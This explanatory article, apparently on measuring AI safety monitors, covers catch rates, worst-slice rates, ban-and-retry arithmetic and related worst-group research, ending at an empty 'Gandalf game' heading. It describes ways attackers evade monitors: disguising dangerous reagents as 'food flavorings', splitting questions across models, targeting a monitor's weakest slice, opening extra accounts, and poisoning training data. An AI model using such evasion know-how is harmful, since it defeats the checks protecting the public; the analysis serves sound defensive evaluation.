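# Catch rates of AI safety monitors by type of attack, and the gaps that adaptive attackers find

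## What a catch rate measures when attackers choose their method

A safety monitor is an automatic system that flags or blocks harmful use of an AI model. Developers use monitors because training a model to refuse dangerous requests does not stop all of them. People find jailbreaks, which are ways to word or disguise a request so that the model answers it anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that monitors on inputs and outputs are now standard for the most capable systems. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* lists monitoring as one of five current practices, along with filtering the training data, safety training, control over who gets access, and evaluations before release.

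The usual measure of a monitor is its catch rate, the share of harmful cases that it flags. A developer runs the monitor on a set of harmful prompts and publishes one percentage. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that a new monitor for its o3 and o4-mini models had stopped 98.7% of risky prompts in a simulated test on biological threats. Dataconomy's *OpenAI adds threat filter to its smartest models* (2025) gave the figure along with OpenAI's caveat that the test did not cover users who try a new prompt after a block. The caveat matters because a catch rate is an average over many kinds of request, and a person seeking help with something dangerous can choose which kind to send.

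### Where monitors sit

Anthropic's early system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), used an input classifier to read the user's prompt before the model answered and an output classifier to read the answer as the model wrote it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who told the model to call dangerous reagents "food flavorings", so that the answer looked harmless to the output classifier, which had not seen the prompt. The replacement, an exchange classifier, reads the prompt together with the answer as the model writes it.

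These classifiers work on text. Some companies release one separately as a guard model, which anyone can attach to their own system to label prompts or answers as harmful or harmless. A probe is a small classifier that instead reads a model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes for every token (a word or piece of a word). Since the model has already computed those numbers, a probe adds little computation. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built one with about 350,000 adjustable parameters for Beam, a language model from the company Reflection AI. Running on its own graphics processor, it slowed Beam's output by 0.6% with 64 people using the model at once. Developers also chain monitors, so that a monitor that needs little computation screens all traffic and passes only the suspicious part to one that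 needs more.

Some misuse cannot be detected from any single message. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) tested an attack in which a weak model without safeguards splits a dangerous question into harmless-looking parts, sends them to a strong model and combines the replies. On fifty hard biology questions, GPT-5 gave the right answer 1.3% of the time when asked directly and 50.6% of the time under their best version of this attack. A monitor that judges each prompt alone may find nothing to flag. Brown and colleagues therefore propose defences that keep a record of each user's queries and judge them together, but these work only while the user stays on one account.

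A catch rate depends on whether a case is defined as a prompt, an answer, a conversation or a user. At the same setting, Alfano and colleagues' probe flagged 65.0% of harmful passages but 80.2% of session records containing at least one harmful passage, because a single flag anywhere in a session counts as catching it.

### Thresholds and false alarms

Most monitors give each case a score and flag it if the score is above a threshold the developer chooses. A lower threshold catches more harmful cases but also flags more harmless ones. The miss rate is the share of harmful cases the monitor doesn't flag, or one minus the catch rate. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it does flag. Neither the catch rate nor the false positive rate is very informative alone, since a monitor that flags everything has a catch rate of 100%.

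Developers usually set the threshold by deciding how many false alarms they will accept. Cunningham and colleagues set theirs so that their exchange classifier would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Alfano and colleagues used two thresholds, which flagged at most 1% and at most 5% of the harmless sessions set aside for calibration. Their probe caught 80.2% of harmful sessions in the test set at the stricter threshold and 94.1% at the looser one. A difference in catch rate between two monitors may therefore be due to their thresholds.

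How many false alarms to tolerate is a commercial and political choice as much as a technical one. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that Anthropic tuned the safeguards of its model Claude Fable 5 to be cautious and accepted that they would sometimes block harmless requests. Developers also decide what counts as harmful. Anthropic trains the classifiers for the same model to sort cybersecurity requests into four categories, from the most clearly dangerous to the most clearly benign. Moving one category across the line between allowed and blocked would change both the catch rate and the false alarm rate.

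Catch rates nearly always come from test sets, because nobody has a list of the harmful cases that a monitor missed on live traffic. SecurityBrief New Zealand quotes OpenAI as admitting that, for a monitor that looks for misbehaving AI agents, it cannot yet confidently measure false negatives on open-ended real traffic. Test sets have labels, but the people who build them choose the mix of cases.

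### The test mix and the attacker's mix

A slice is a subgroup of cases that share some feature, such as their language, their length, the category of harm or the channel through which they reach the model. The test mix is the share of the test set that each slice makes up. Write $w_s$ for the share of slice $s$ and $c_s$ for the monitor's catch rate in that slice. The pooled catch rate, over all harmful test cases together, is then the weighted average

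$$C = \sum_s w_s c_s, \qquad \sum_s w_s = 1.$$

Take an invented monitor and a test set of 1,000 harmful prompts.

| Slice | Prompts | Share of test set | Catch rate | Prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 900 | 90% | 99% | 891 |
| Long documents | 80 | 8% | 90% | 72 |
| Rare language | 20 | 2% | 25% | 5 |
| All | 1,000 | 100% | 96.8% | 968 |

The developer can truthfully publish a pooled catch rate of 96.8%. The rare language barely affects that figure because it makes up only 2% of the test. If the monitor missed every rare-language prompt, the pooled rate would fall by half a point, to 96.3%.

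An attacker has no reason to copy the test mix. If he puts a share $a_s$ of his attempts into slice $s$, the catch rate he meets is

$$C_a = \sum_s a_s c_s \ge \min_s c_s,$$

and he reaches the lower bound by putting everything into the weakest slice. Here that is 25%. The monitor is the same, and so is every number in the catch-rate column; only the weights have changed.

Real detectors have gaps this large. *SALLIE* (2026) tests a system that examines a model's hidden states to detect jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants in material the model will read. One version missed 1% of the attacks in the VPI-Bench collection and all 140 in another collection, Astra. A version built on a different underlying model missed none of the Astra attacks, so the gap depended on the combination of monitor and attack and would have been hard to predict from the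 attacks alone. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) reports that some detectors caught long, explicit prompts but missed short ones that still worked.

Alfano and colleagues found a narrower spread. At the strict threshold, their probe caught 92.1% of harmful sessions from their own automated attack campaign and 72.7% of those from deployment data. The pooled rate was 80.2%, but a test set containing only the campaign's sessions would have given a rate twelve points higher. When two monitors are tested on different mixes of sessions, the one with the higher catch rate in every category can still have the lower pooled rate, which is called Simpson's paradox.

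The worst-slice catch rate is the lowest rate among the measured slices. Each slice's rate is an average, so the monitor may catch some kinds of attack within the slice less often. Suppose half of the rare-language prompts are short and half are long, and the monitor catches 5% of the short ones and 45% of the long ones. The slice's rate is 25%, but an attacker who uses only short prompts faces a rate of 5%. Splitting a slice can never raise the worst-slice rate, because at least one part must have a rate at or below the slice's average.

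An attacker who can switch methods can also achieve a higher success rate than any single method does. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) discusses this rate, which is the share of attack goals that an attacker achieves within a stated number of attempts per goal. It argues that variants of one attack often succeed on different prompts, so the variants together can succeed on more prompts than the best one does alone.

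### Several attempts and a ban

One attempt is rarely the whole story. Suppose the developer bans an account at its third flag, the attacker needs a single success, and his attempts are independent, each meeting a catch rate $c$. He fails only if the monitor flags his first three attempts in a row, which happens with probability $c^3$. His chance of one success before the ban is therefore

$$1 - c^3.$$

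| How the attacker picks each attempt | Catch rate he meets | Chance of a success before the ban |
|---|---|---|
| At random from the test mix | 96.8% | 9.3% |
| At random, each slice equally likely | 71.3% | 63.7% |
| Always in the rare language | 25% | 98.4% |

The attacker in the middle row doesn't know which slice is weak, but his mix of attacks differs from the test set's. Even without that knowledge, he could do better by trying each slice once. The chance that the monitor catches all three attempts is then $0.99 \times 0.90 \times 0.25$, or 22.3%, so he has a 77.7% chance of getting at least one past it.

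The same formula can be applied to published figures. If every rewording were an independent attempt against a monitor that stops 98.7% of attempts, a user who was never banned would have an even chance of getting through by the 53rd. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers still get past safeguards about half the time when they have ten attempts. If those attempts were independent, a 50% success rate over ten would correspond to safeguards that stop 93.3% of single attempts. The 50% and 93.3% figures could describe the same system, but they would give readers very different impressions of it.

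Independence is a strong assumption, and it can overstate or understate how much an attacker gains by retrying. If the catch rate for rare languages is 25% because the monitor always catches a quarter of the possible goals and never catches the rest, an attacker with a fixed goal would succeed 75% of the time, and retrying would not help him. But an adaptive attacker changes what he tries in response to the defence and his own blocked attempts, so his third attempt may be much better than his first. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (2026) uses a narrower definition of "adaptive", under which the attacker must use the score or decision of some version of the monitor while building the attack. Learning from the model's own refusals is not enough.

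Alfano and colleagues took attacks that had succeeded against Beam, found by an automated attacker called Shade, and replayed them to see which ones the probe would have flagged. At the looser threshold, the share of all attempts that succeeded without a flag fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. Shade had adapted to Beam but had received no feedback from the probe, so the result measures how well the probe intercepts attacks designed without it. Even so, 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours tested (18%) still had at least one successful attack that the probe did not flag. For an attacker who knows which attack to use, the remaining gap is that 18% of behaviours rather than 0.56% of attempts.

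### What holds the attacker back

The 98.4% in the table applies to an attacker who already knows where the gap is. Finding it takes time, and each failed attempt may be flagged. With three slices, the search is trivial. With thirty, of which 29 have a catch rate of 99% and one has 25%, an attacker who picks at random has about a 10% chance of a success before his third flag, hardly more than with the test mix. But attackers may not have to search for the gap themselves. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) points out that people with no harmful aims may find a jailbreak and share it. Automation also makes the search faster. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its automated attack system needed 24 to 48 hours to match or beat what human bounty hunters had found over weeks to months.

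A ban makes each failure a greater setback only if a new account is hard to get. Ten accounts, each allowed three flags, give an attacker thirty attempts. At the pooled catch rate of 96.8%, that raises his chance of getting through at least once from 9.3% to 62%. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that suspends accounts after repeated suspicious requests, then warns the user, then bans him, and checks identities so that he cannot easily return. They suggest measuring the effect in hours. One team of testers tries to get past the identity checks, and the developer adds the time this takes to the time recorded for the testers who look for jailbreaks.

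Bans work far better against attackers who need many answers. Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* describes a would-be bioterrorist who needs 100 answers, a monitor that catches only 5% of his queries, and human reviewers who ban him at the first catch. The chance that the monitor catches him before he finishes is $1 - 0.95^{100}$, or 99.4%. The invented monitor shows the same effect. In the rare language, with a ban at the third flag, an attacker who needs one answer succeeds 98.4% of the time, one who needs ten succeeds 39% of the time, and one who needs twenty succeeds 6% of the time. How much this should reassure a developer depends on the harm. Redwood Research concedes that a few very good answers might be enough for some attackers, and its 5% monitor would catch someone who needs only ten answers just 40% of the time.

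Finally, an answer from the weak slice may be worth less to the attacker, because disguising a request tends to make the model's answer worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, using two disguises that evade classifiers. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% without disguise to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. If an answer in slice $s$ has the value $v_s$ to the attacker, he gains most per attempt where $(1 - c_s)v_s$ is largest, which need not be where the catch rate is lowest. In the example, though, he gets past the monitor 75% of the time in the rare language and 10% of the time with long documents, so he would switch to long documents only if a rare-language answer were worth less than about 13% as much as a long-document answer. The gap between 32.3% and 49% also worried Cunningham and colleagues, because it suggests that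 attackers can find disguises that preserve more of the model's ability.

### What a developer should report

Evaluators report a monitor's performance in three ways. The pooled catch rate is the share of harmful requests the monitor catches across a stated mix. The worst-slice catch rate is the share it catches when an attacker knows the weakest of the measured slices and stays there. The third measure is the hours, money or banned accounts it takes an attacker to find a gap, after which the monitor is no longer an obstacle.

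## Bird photographs and chest X-rays: where worst-group accuracy came from

The worst-slice catch rate comes from research on image classifiers, where researchers call a slice a group. Worst-group accuracy is the share of cases that a classifier gets right in the group where it does worst. The researchers wanted to know what happens when a classifier that looks good on average is used on a different mix of cases, and they were not thinking about attackers. Two papers from 2019 set out the problem, one with groups that the researchers had built and one with a group that nobody had noticed.

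### Waterbirds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds (seabirds and waterfowl) from landbirds. In the training images, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds appear over land. A classifier could therefore reach 95% average accuracy on these images by looking only at the background.

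Two kinds of bird and two backgrounds give four groups. Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network in the usual way, by minimising its average error. They ran the same experiment on two existing datasets with similarly misleading correlations. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, few of the blond people are men. In MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, words like "never" usually appear in pairs that contradict each other.

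| Dataset | Smallest group in training | Average test accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land, 56 of 4,795 | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | Blond men, 1,387 of 162,770 | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | Second sentence follows from the first but contains a negation, 1,521 of 206,175 | 82.5% | 65.7% |

The Waterbirds test set has as many waterbirds on land as on water, because a test set with the training mix would have contained too few of the rare images to measure accuracy on them reliably. To calculate average accuracy, Sagawa and colleagues weighted the four groups' accuracies by their shares of the training data. A developer testing a monitor can likewise collect extra cases from rare slices, then weight each slice's catch rate by its share of the mix that the pooled catch rate is supposed to describe.

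### Training for the worst group

Sagawa and colleagues then tried to train for the worst group directly, with a method called group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. A classifier's loss on an example is a number that measures how wrong its answer is. If $L_g(\theta)$ is the average loss in group $g$ for a model with parameters $\theta$, ordinary training minimises the average over all examples, while group DRO solves

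$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta).$$

The reasoning starts from the broader aim of building a classifier that does well on any mixture of the groups. The worst mixture consists entirely of the worst group, for the same reason that an attacker does best where a monitor is weakest.

The algorithm keeps a weight for each group and repeats four steps:

1. Pick a group at random and draw one training example from it.
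2. Compute the loss $\ell$ on that example and multiply the group's weight by $e^{\eta \ell}$, where $\eta$ is a small step size.
3. Rescale all the weights so that they add up to one.
4. Adjust the model to reduce its loss on the example, by an amount proportional to the group's new weight.

Suppose the four groups start with weights of 0.25, the step size is 0.1, and the algorithm draws an image of a waterbird on land, on which the model's loss is 2. That group's weight rises to 0.289 and the other three fall to 0.237. Over many rounds, the groups on which the model does badly gain weight, and their examples have more effect on the model's training. Updating the weights added less than 5% to the training time.

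At first, group DRO hardly helped. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 41.1% with both ordinary training and group DRO. Large networks can fit every training example, and both methods had reduced the training loss to almost zero in every group, so group DRO had no high-loss group left to improve. The networks had learned little from the rare examples that applied to new ones, since a network can classify a group as small as the 56 training images of waterbirds on land correctly by memorising it.

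The remedy was to stop the network from fitting the training data perfectly. Sagawa and colleagues did this either with a penalty on large parameters, 10,000 times the usual strength for Waterbirds, or by stopping training after a single pass through the images. Group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds of 84.6% with the penalty and 86.0% with early stopping. Ordinary training under the same restrictions fell to 21.3% and 6.7% respectively, because when a network cannot fit every example, minimising average loss leaves the rare group poorly fitted. Adding a term to group DRO that allowed for worse results on new examples from small groups raised worst-group accuracy with the penalty from 84.6% to 90.5%, but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

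Later work cast more doubt on group DRO as a training method than on worst-group accuracy as a measure. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, matched the best methods of the time just by balancing the groups or classes in the training data. They found that group labels matter most when choosing between trained models and much less during training. On medical records, *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) found no method that consistently beat ordinary training for the patient groups with the worst results, but some of its subgroups were too small to show a difference. Group DRO also needs a group label on every training and validation example, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes. For a developer with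 a limited budget, these results favour labelling the groups in the test set first.

### The patients without a chest drain

People can only label groups they have thought of. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a chest X-ray classifier that detects conditions including pneumothorax, a collapsed lung caused by air trapped in the chest. The paper measured the classifier's performance by AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier has an AUC of 1.

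The classifier's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87, in line with published results. Doctors treat a pneumothorax by draining the air through a chest tube, which is easy to see on an X-ray. The AUC was 0.94 on patients with a tube and 0.77 on patients without one. Since 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a tube, the overall figure mostly reflected performance on patients whom doctors had already treated. The classifier did worse on untreated patients, who needed it most because an untreated pneumothorax can kill.

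The dataset's labels covered 14 chest conditions, and a drain is a treatment, so nobody had labelled this group. The team found the gap when a radiologist reviewed the classifier's errors and saw that many of the missed cases had no drain. He then labelled the pneumothorax cases in the test set by hand. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call the general problem hidden stratification, in which a class contains unrecognised subgroups and the larger ones dominate the overall score. Reviewing errors can expose such a subgroup only if the reviewer recognises what the errors have in common. Listing subgroups in advance finds only those that the person making the list already suspects. A simple clustering algorithm also separated many of the cases with drains from those without.

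The same paper has an example closer to monitoring, because it measures the catch rate, which doctors call sensitivity. A classifier for hip fractures had a sensitivity of 98.1% over 643 fractures, but 91.1% for the 81 fractures of one anatomical type and 90.0% for the 38 that a radiologist had marked as subtle.

Guidance on testing medical AI has since begun to address hidden stratification. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advises developers to test each relevant subgroup separately and says subgroup results are an important requirement for approval by the FDA, the US regulator. Separate testing requires records of who belongs to which subgroup. According to *Beyond Metadata* (2026), the subgroups in hospitals' readily available records do not always match the cases on which the classifiers fail.

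### A ceiling that needs no labels

Even with no slice labels at all, a pooled miss rate limits how bad a slice can be. Let $m$ be the pooled miss rate, and take a slice that makes up a share $p$ of the harmful test cases and has a miss rate $r$. The misses in the slice make up a share $pr$ of all harmful cases and cannot outnumber the misses in the whole test set, so $pr \le m$ and

$$r \le \min\left(1, \frac{m}{p}\right).$$

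The hypothetical monitor with a pooled catch rate of 96.8% missed 32 of 1,000 harmful prompts. A slice of 5% contains 50 prompts, so its miss rate could be at most 64%, if all 32 misses fell in it. A slice of 3.2% or less contains at most 32 prompts, so the monitor could have missed every one despite its pooled catch rate.

This is the tightest limit that $m$ and $p$ alone can give. *Boosted CVaR Classification* (2021) proves that the worst error rate over all subgroups of a given size equals it, since one can always build a subgroup by collecting the errors first. By the same arithmetic, OpenAI's figure of 98.7% for its biological-threat monitor is compatible with the monitor catching nothing in a slice of 1.3%. To guarantee a miss rate of at most 10% in every slice as small as 1%, a developer would need a pooled miss rate of at most 0.1%.

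The ceiling can also be far too pessimistic. In the hip-fracture data, $m$ is 1.9% and subtle fractures make up 5.9% of the cases, so their miss rate could have been as high as 32%, when it was actually 10%. The ceiling counts "everything the monitor missed" as a slice, but an attacker can aim for that slice only if its members share something he can recognise.

### A sharper estimate

*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) excludes slices picked only by looking at which cases the model got wrong. The evaluator chooses a set of attributes $Z$, such as a prompt's language and length, and a minimum share $\alpha$. A subgroup counts only if it differs from the whole population in those attributes and makes up at least $\alpha$ of it.

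For a monitor, let $\mu(Z)$ be the miss rate among harmful prompts with attributes $Z$. The worst subgroup of size $\alpha$ then consists of the prompts with the highest values of $\mu(Z)$, taken from the top until they make up a share $\alpha$. If $q_{1-\alpha}$ is the value of $\mu(Z)$ at which that share is reached, and no large block of prompts sits exactly at it, the worst-case miss rate is

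$$W_\alpha = \mathbb{E}\left[\mu(Z) \mid \mu(Z) \ge q_{1-\alpha}\right].$$

Investors use this average over the bad tail to measure risk, and call it conditional value at risk. If a block falls at the cutoff, the evaluator counts only enough of it to fill the share.

For the invented monitor, the worst 5% of the test set is made up of all the rare-language prompts (2% of the set, with a 75% miss rate) and enough long documents to fill the other 3% (with a 10% miss rate). The monitor's miss rate on this 5% is $(2 \times 75\% + 3 \times 10\%)/5 = 36\%$. The last column of the table shows the short and long halves of the rare-language prompts separately, with miss rates of 95% and 55%.

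| Smallest subgroup considered | Ceiling from the pooled rate | Estimate with three slices | Estimate with rare-language prompts split by length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32% | 23% | 23% |
| 5% | 64% | 36% | 36% |
| 2% | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| 1% | 100% | 75% | 95% |

The estimate depends heavily on the choice of $Z$. Adding attributes can only raise the worst case, and if $Z$ were the full text of each prompt, the estimate would return to the ceiling. The calculation can also start from the highest acceptable miss rate and give the smallest subgroup size at which the monitor still meets it. With a limit of 10%, the guarantee for the invented monitor is weak, since it covers only subgroups that make up at least 24.4% of the test mix.

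In practice nobody knows $\mu(Z)$, and few prompts share exactly the same attributes. Li and colleagues therefore train a model on part of the data to predict the loss from $Z$. On the rest of the data, they average the highest $\alpha$ share of the predicted losses, then correct the result by the average gap between actual and predicted losses within that share. They rotate the parts so that every case is used both to train the model and to compute the average.

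The method assumes that the test cases are independent draws from one population and that the classifier did not train on them. Jailbreaks made by varying a few templates would not be independent. The confidence intervals also require that the fitted model's errors shrink quickly enough as data accumulate, and that the values of $\mu(Z)$ spread smoothly around the cutoff, which they do not for a few discrete slices like those in the table. Li and colleagues prove other error bounds that don't require this smoothness, but these widen in proportion to $1/\alpha$, so small subgroups need far more data.

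There is some evidence that the worst-case estimate is useful. Li and colleagues compared four classifiers that sort satellite images by land use. On images from before 2014, all four were right about 60% of the time, and the classifier with the best average loss did not have the best worst-case estimate. The estimates used only these older images, but the classifier with the best estimate did best on images from 2016 to 2018. It was right 56% of the time overall and 38% of the time in Africa, the hardest region, compared with 51–53% and 31–33% for the others.

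### Groups that attackers make

The groups in all these studies exist whether or not anyone builds a classifier. The later satellite images, for example, were not chosen to fool one. An attacker, however, can deliberately shift toward the groups a classifier handles worst. The theory handles this part of the problem well, because group DRO protects against any mixture of the listed groups, including one chosen by an attacker who knows which group is weakest.

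But an attacker can also invent a group that no test set contains. Before anyone thought of telling a model to call dangerous reagents "food flavorings", that disguise made up a share $p = 0$ of every test set. The inequality $pr \le m$ then holds for any miss rate $r$, so even a perfect pooled score would not limit how often a monitor could miss the disguise. The estimate of Li and colleagues can't account for such a group either. It also assumes that prompts with given attributes will be as easy to catch in future as they were in the test, but an attacker can keep a prompt's language and length while changing everything else.

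The same limit applies without a human attacker. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) points out that group DRO covers only the kinds of variation present in its source data. In its experiments, an algorithm searched for the hardest plausible new setting in a task with coloured digits, and group DRO's error there was much larger than standard benchmarks show.

This matters less when a new attack resembles one of the listed groups. Sagawa and colleagues repeated the CelebA experiment with the wrong groups, using lipstick in place of gender and adding four irrelevant features such as eyeglasses. Worst-group accuracy, measured on the correct groups, was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when the correct groups were used in training and 37.8% with ordinary training. An imperfect list can therefore still help if the real weakness overlaps with something on it.

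Attacks on language models do not always overlap in this way. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested several safeguards against two families of attack, one that evolves prompts by genetic search and one in which a language model writes them. A guard model let through 3% of the genetic attacks and 19% of the language-model attacks, although the genetic search tried a median of 720 candidate prompts per harmful behaviour and the language model only 24. With a safeguard that instead adds a prompt urging the model to refuse, 75% of the genetic attacks and 7% of the language-model attacks succeeded. A test that used only the genetic search would have missed the family of attacks that the guard model handled worse.

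In live use, the list of groups keeps growing. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a guardrail run by the security company Sangfor, which most often fails on new jailbreak techniques and on harmful topics absent from its training data, such as requests for help with gambling. To find new topics, the system measures how much each conversation differs from the training data. It selects those that differ more than 99% of the training examples differ from the rest of that data. It has no reliable automatic way to spot new jailbreak techniques, because they vary too much.

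### Does worst-case training stop attackers?

Zhang, Birrell and colleagues applied this idea to training language models to refuse in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026). They started from methods that disturb a model's internal representation of a harmful prompt to push the model towards complying, then train it to refuse anyway. These methods weight every disturbed example equally. Zhang and colleagues gave more weight to the examples with the highest loss, using an exponential rule much like group DRO's but applied to single examples instead of groups.

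On Mistral-7B, a small open model, the average success rate of four kinds of attack fell from 44.1% to 20.6%. The success rate of the most effective kind, an undisguised harmful request, fell from 67.5% to 32.5%. The test used only 40 harmful behaviours. On another small model, Zephyr-7B, the same change cut average attack success from 22.6% to 12.1%, but the model's score on simple harmless requests fell from 97.5% to 47.5%. Weighting the hard examples too heavily made the defence worse again. Zhang and colleagues state that there is no guarantee that the method works against attacks very different from those in training.

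Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, think the main problem is that adversarial training searches for the worst case only near the prompts it already has. As a result, models that resist elaborate attacks still comply when someone puts the request in the past tense or translates it. To generate more prompts, they start from a harmful answer and use a language model that can work backwards to produce 1,000 prompts that might lead to it, then keep the 16 most effective for training. The resulting models resisted attacks considerably better than models trained on fixed datasets.

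They also prove that if the generator's prompts are close to the true distribution, performance on generated prompts will be close to performance on real ones. But the true distribution is natural language, and an attacker can write prompts that hardly anyone else would. Both papers are about training models to refuse, not training separate monitors, so the results apply to monitors only by analogy.

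Worst-group training can even help an attacker who can tamper with the training data. Just Train Twice, a common method for when group labels are missing, trains a first model, treats the examples that model gets wrong as members of a neglected group, and repeats them many times when training a second model. In *Like Oil and Water*, Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025) planted mislabelled images in 1% of CelebA's training data, each with a hidden trigger meant to make the classifier fail later. The first model got 99.9% of the planted images wrong, so the method repeated them along with the genuine rare cases. The trigger then worked 97.7% of the time, compared with 0.3% when the researchers kept the planted images out of the repeated set.

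Filtering out suspicious examples caused the reverse problem. A defence that removes outliers also removed rare but genuine images. Worst-group accuracy on a CelebA subset was 40.5% with this defence, compared with 54.8% when the researchers shielded those images from removal. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, planted examples will usually have a higher loss than genuine rare ones, so a rule that selects examples by loss cannot pick out the rare group alone. A monitor that retrained automatically on its own apparent mistakes in live traffic could be open to the same attack. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* describes a system that generates training data from a new failure only after Sangfor's defence team has confirmed it.

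## The Gandalf game and pooled rates that mislead

A developer who compares two monitors by their pooled catch rates can choose the worse one. Suppose two monitors each face 1,000 harmful requests, some direct and others disguised with, for example, a fictional setting or a code.

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct requests caught | 190 of 200 (95%) | 720 of 800 (90%) |
| Disguised requests caught | 480 of 800 (60%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
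| All requests caught | 670 of 1,000 (67%) | 820 of 1,000 (82%) |

Monitor A catches a larger share of both kinds of request, yet its pooled rate is 15 points lower because its test had four times as many disguised requests, which are hard for both monitors to catch. This is Simpson's paradox, named after the statistician Edward Simpson, who described it in a 1951 paper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) gives an example from the Covid-19 pandemic. In early data, a larger share of patients died in China than in Italy within every age group, but the overall share was larger in Italy because its patients were older.

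### Why an equal mix rules out a reversal

The gap between the two pooled rates has two parts. Let $w^A_s$ and $w^B_s$ be the shares of slice $s$ in the two tests, and $c^A_s$ and $c^B_s$ the two monitors' catch rates in that slice. Then

$$C^A - C^B = \sum_s w^A_s\,(c^A_s - c^B_s) + \sum_s (w^A_s - w^B_s)\,c^B_s.$$

The first sum is the difference between the two monitors' catch rates on A's mix, which is $0.2 \times 5 + 0.8 \times 10 = 9$ points in A's favour. The second sum is the change in B's rate when B moves from its own mix to A's. B would catch 58% of requests instead of 82%, a loss of 24 points. The total is $9 - 24 = -15$ points.

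If both monitors face the same mix, the second sum is zero. The first sum is a weighted average of the differences within each slice, so it is positive whenever all of those differences are. A therefore has the higher pooled rate on any common mix, with 67% to B's 58% on A's mix and 88% to 82% on B's mix. A reversal is also impossible, whatever the mixes, if A's lowest slice rate is above B's highest, because a pooled rate always lies between the lowest and highest slice rates.

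Ranking the monitors by their worst-slice catch rate cannot reverse their order either. B does even worse than A in A's worst slice, so B's lowest rate must be below A's. An attacker who knew both monitors would send only disguised requests and would prefer to face B.

All of this assumes that a slice contains the same kinds of request in both tests. If A's testers wrote more cunning disguises than B's testers did, even the slice rates could put A and B in the wrong order.

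### Where the mixes differ

Live traffic changes over time, partly because attackers whose direct requests fail move on to disguised ones. If monitor A replaced monitor B in January, this could shift the traffic from B's mix to A's, and the catch rate would fall from 82% to 67% even though A is the better monitor.

Red teamers choose which attacks to try, and they put most of their effort into those they expect to succeed. Against a strong monitor, they give up on simple attacks sooner, so attacks that are hard to catch make up a larger share of that monitor's record.

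Different firms' test sets have little in common. OpenAI's 98.7% came from simulated requests about biological threats, while the 80.2% that Alfano and colleagues reported came from cybersecurity sessions, so comparing the two numbers doesn't show which monitor is better.

Simulations cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy put the chance of a reversal in randomly generated data at 3% or less. That low figure offers little reassurance here because attackers don't choose their methods at random.

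### Averages that hide a falling slice

A reversal needs two monitors, or one monitor at two times, and whichever has the higher pooled rate must have the lower rate in every slice. Masking is simpler and needs only one monitor, whose average hides a low rate in some slice. The invented monitor that caught 96.8% of all requests but 25% of those in a rare language is an example. An average can also hide a decline in one slice when a developer updates a system, even if the test mix stays the same.

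Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, found a case of this in research on bias. They trained three open language models to give less gender-biased answers, then tested whether the training had affected answers about other attributes, such as age, religion and physical appearance. The test, BBQ, has 58,492 multiple-choice questions. Half are ambiguous, so the right answer is "unknown" or something similar. The other half contain enough information to identify the right person. The table gives the share of correct answers about physical appearance before and after training.

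| Model | All questions | Ambiguous | Unambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 68.7% → 75.1% | 88.8% → 77.8% | 47.3% → 72.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% → 65.7% | 57.6% → 43.3% | 68.0% → 88.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77.5% → 80.7% | 88.1% → 85.7% | 66.9% → 75.6% |

All three models improved overall but got worse on the ambiguous questions. Paraschou and colleagues connect this to Simpson's paradox, but it is masking, because accuracy on the unambiguous half rose along with the total. The two halves were almost equal in size before and after training, so a true reversal was hardly possible. Training may have made the models more likely to name a person. That would help when the question contains the answer and hurt when it doesn't, much as lowering a monitor's threshold produces more catches and more false alarms.

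### The Gandalf game

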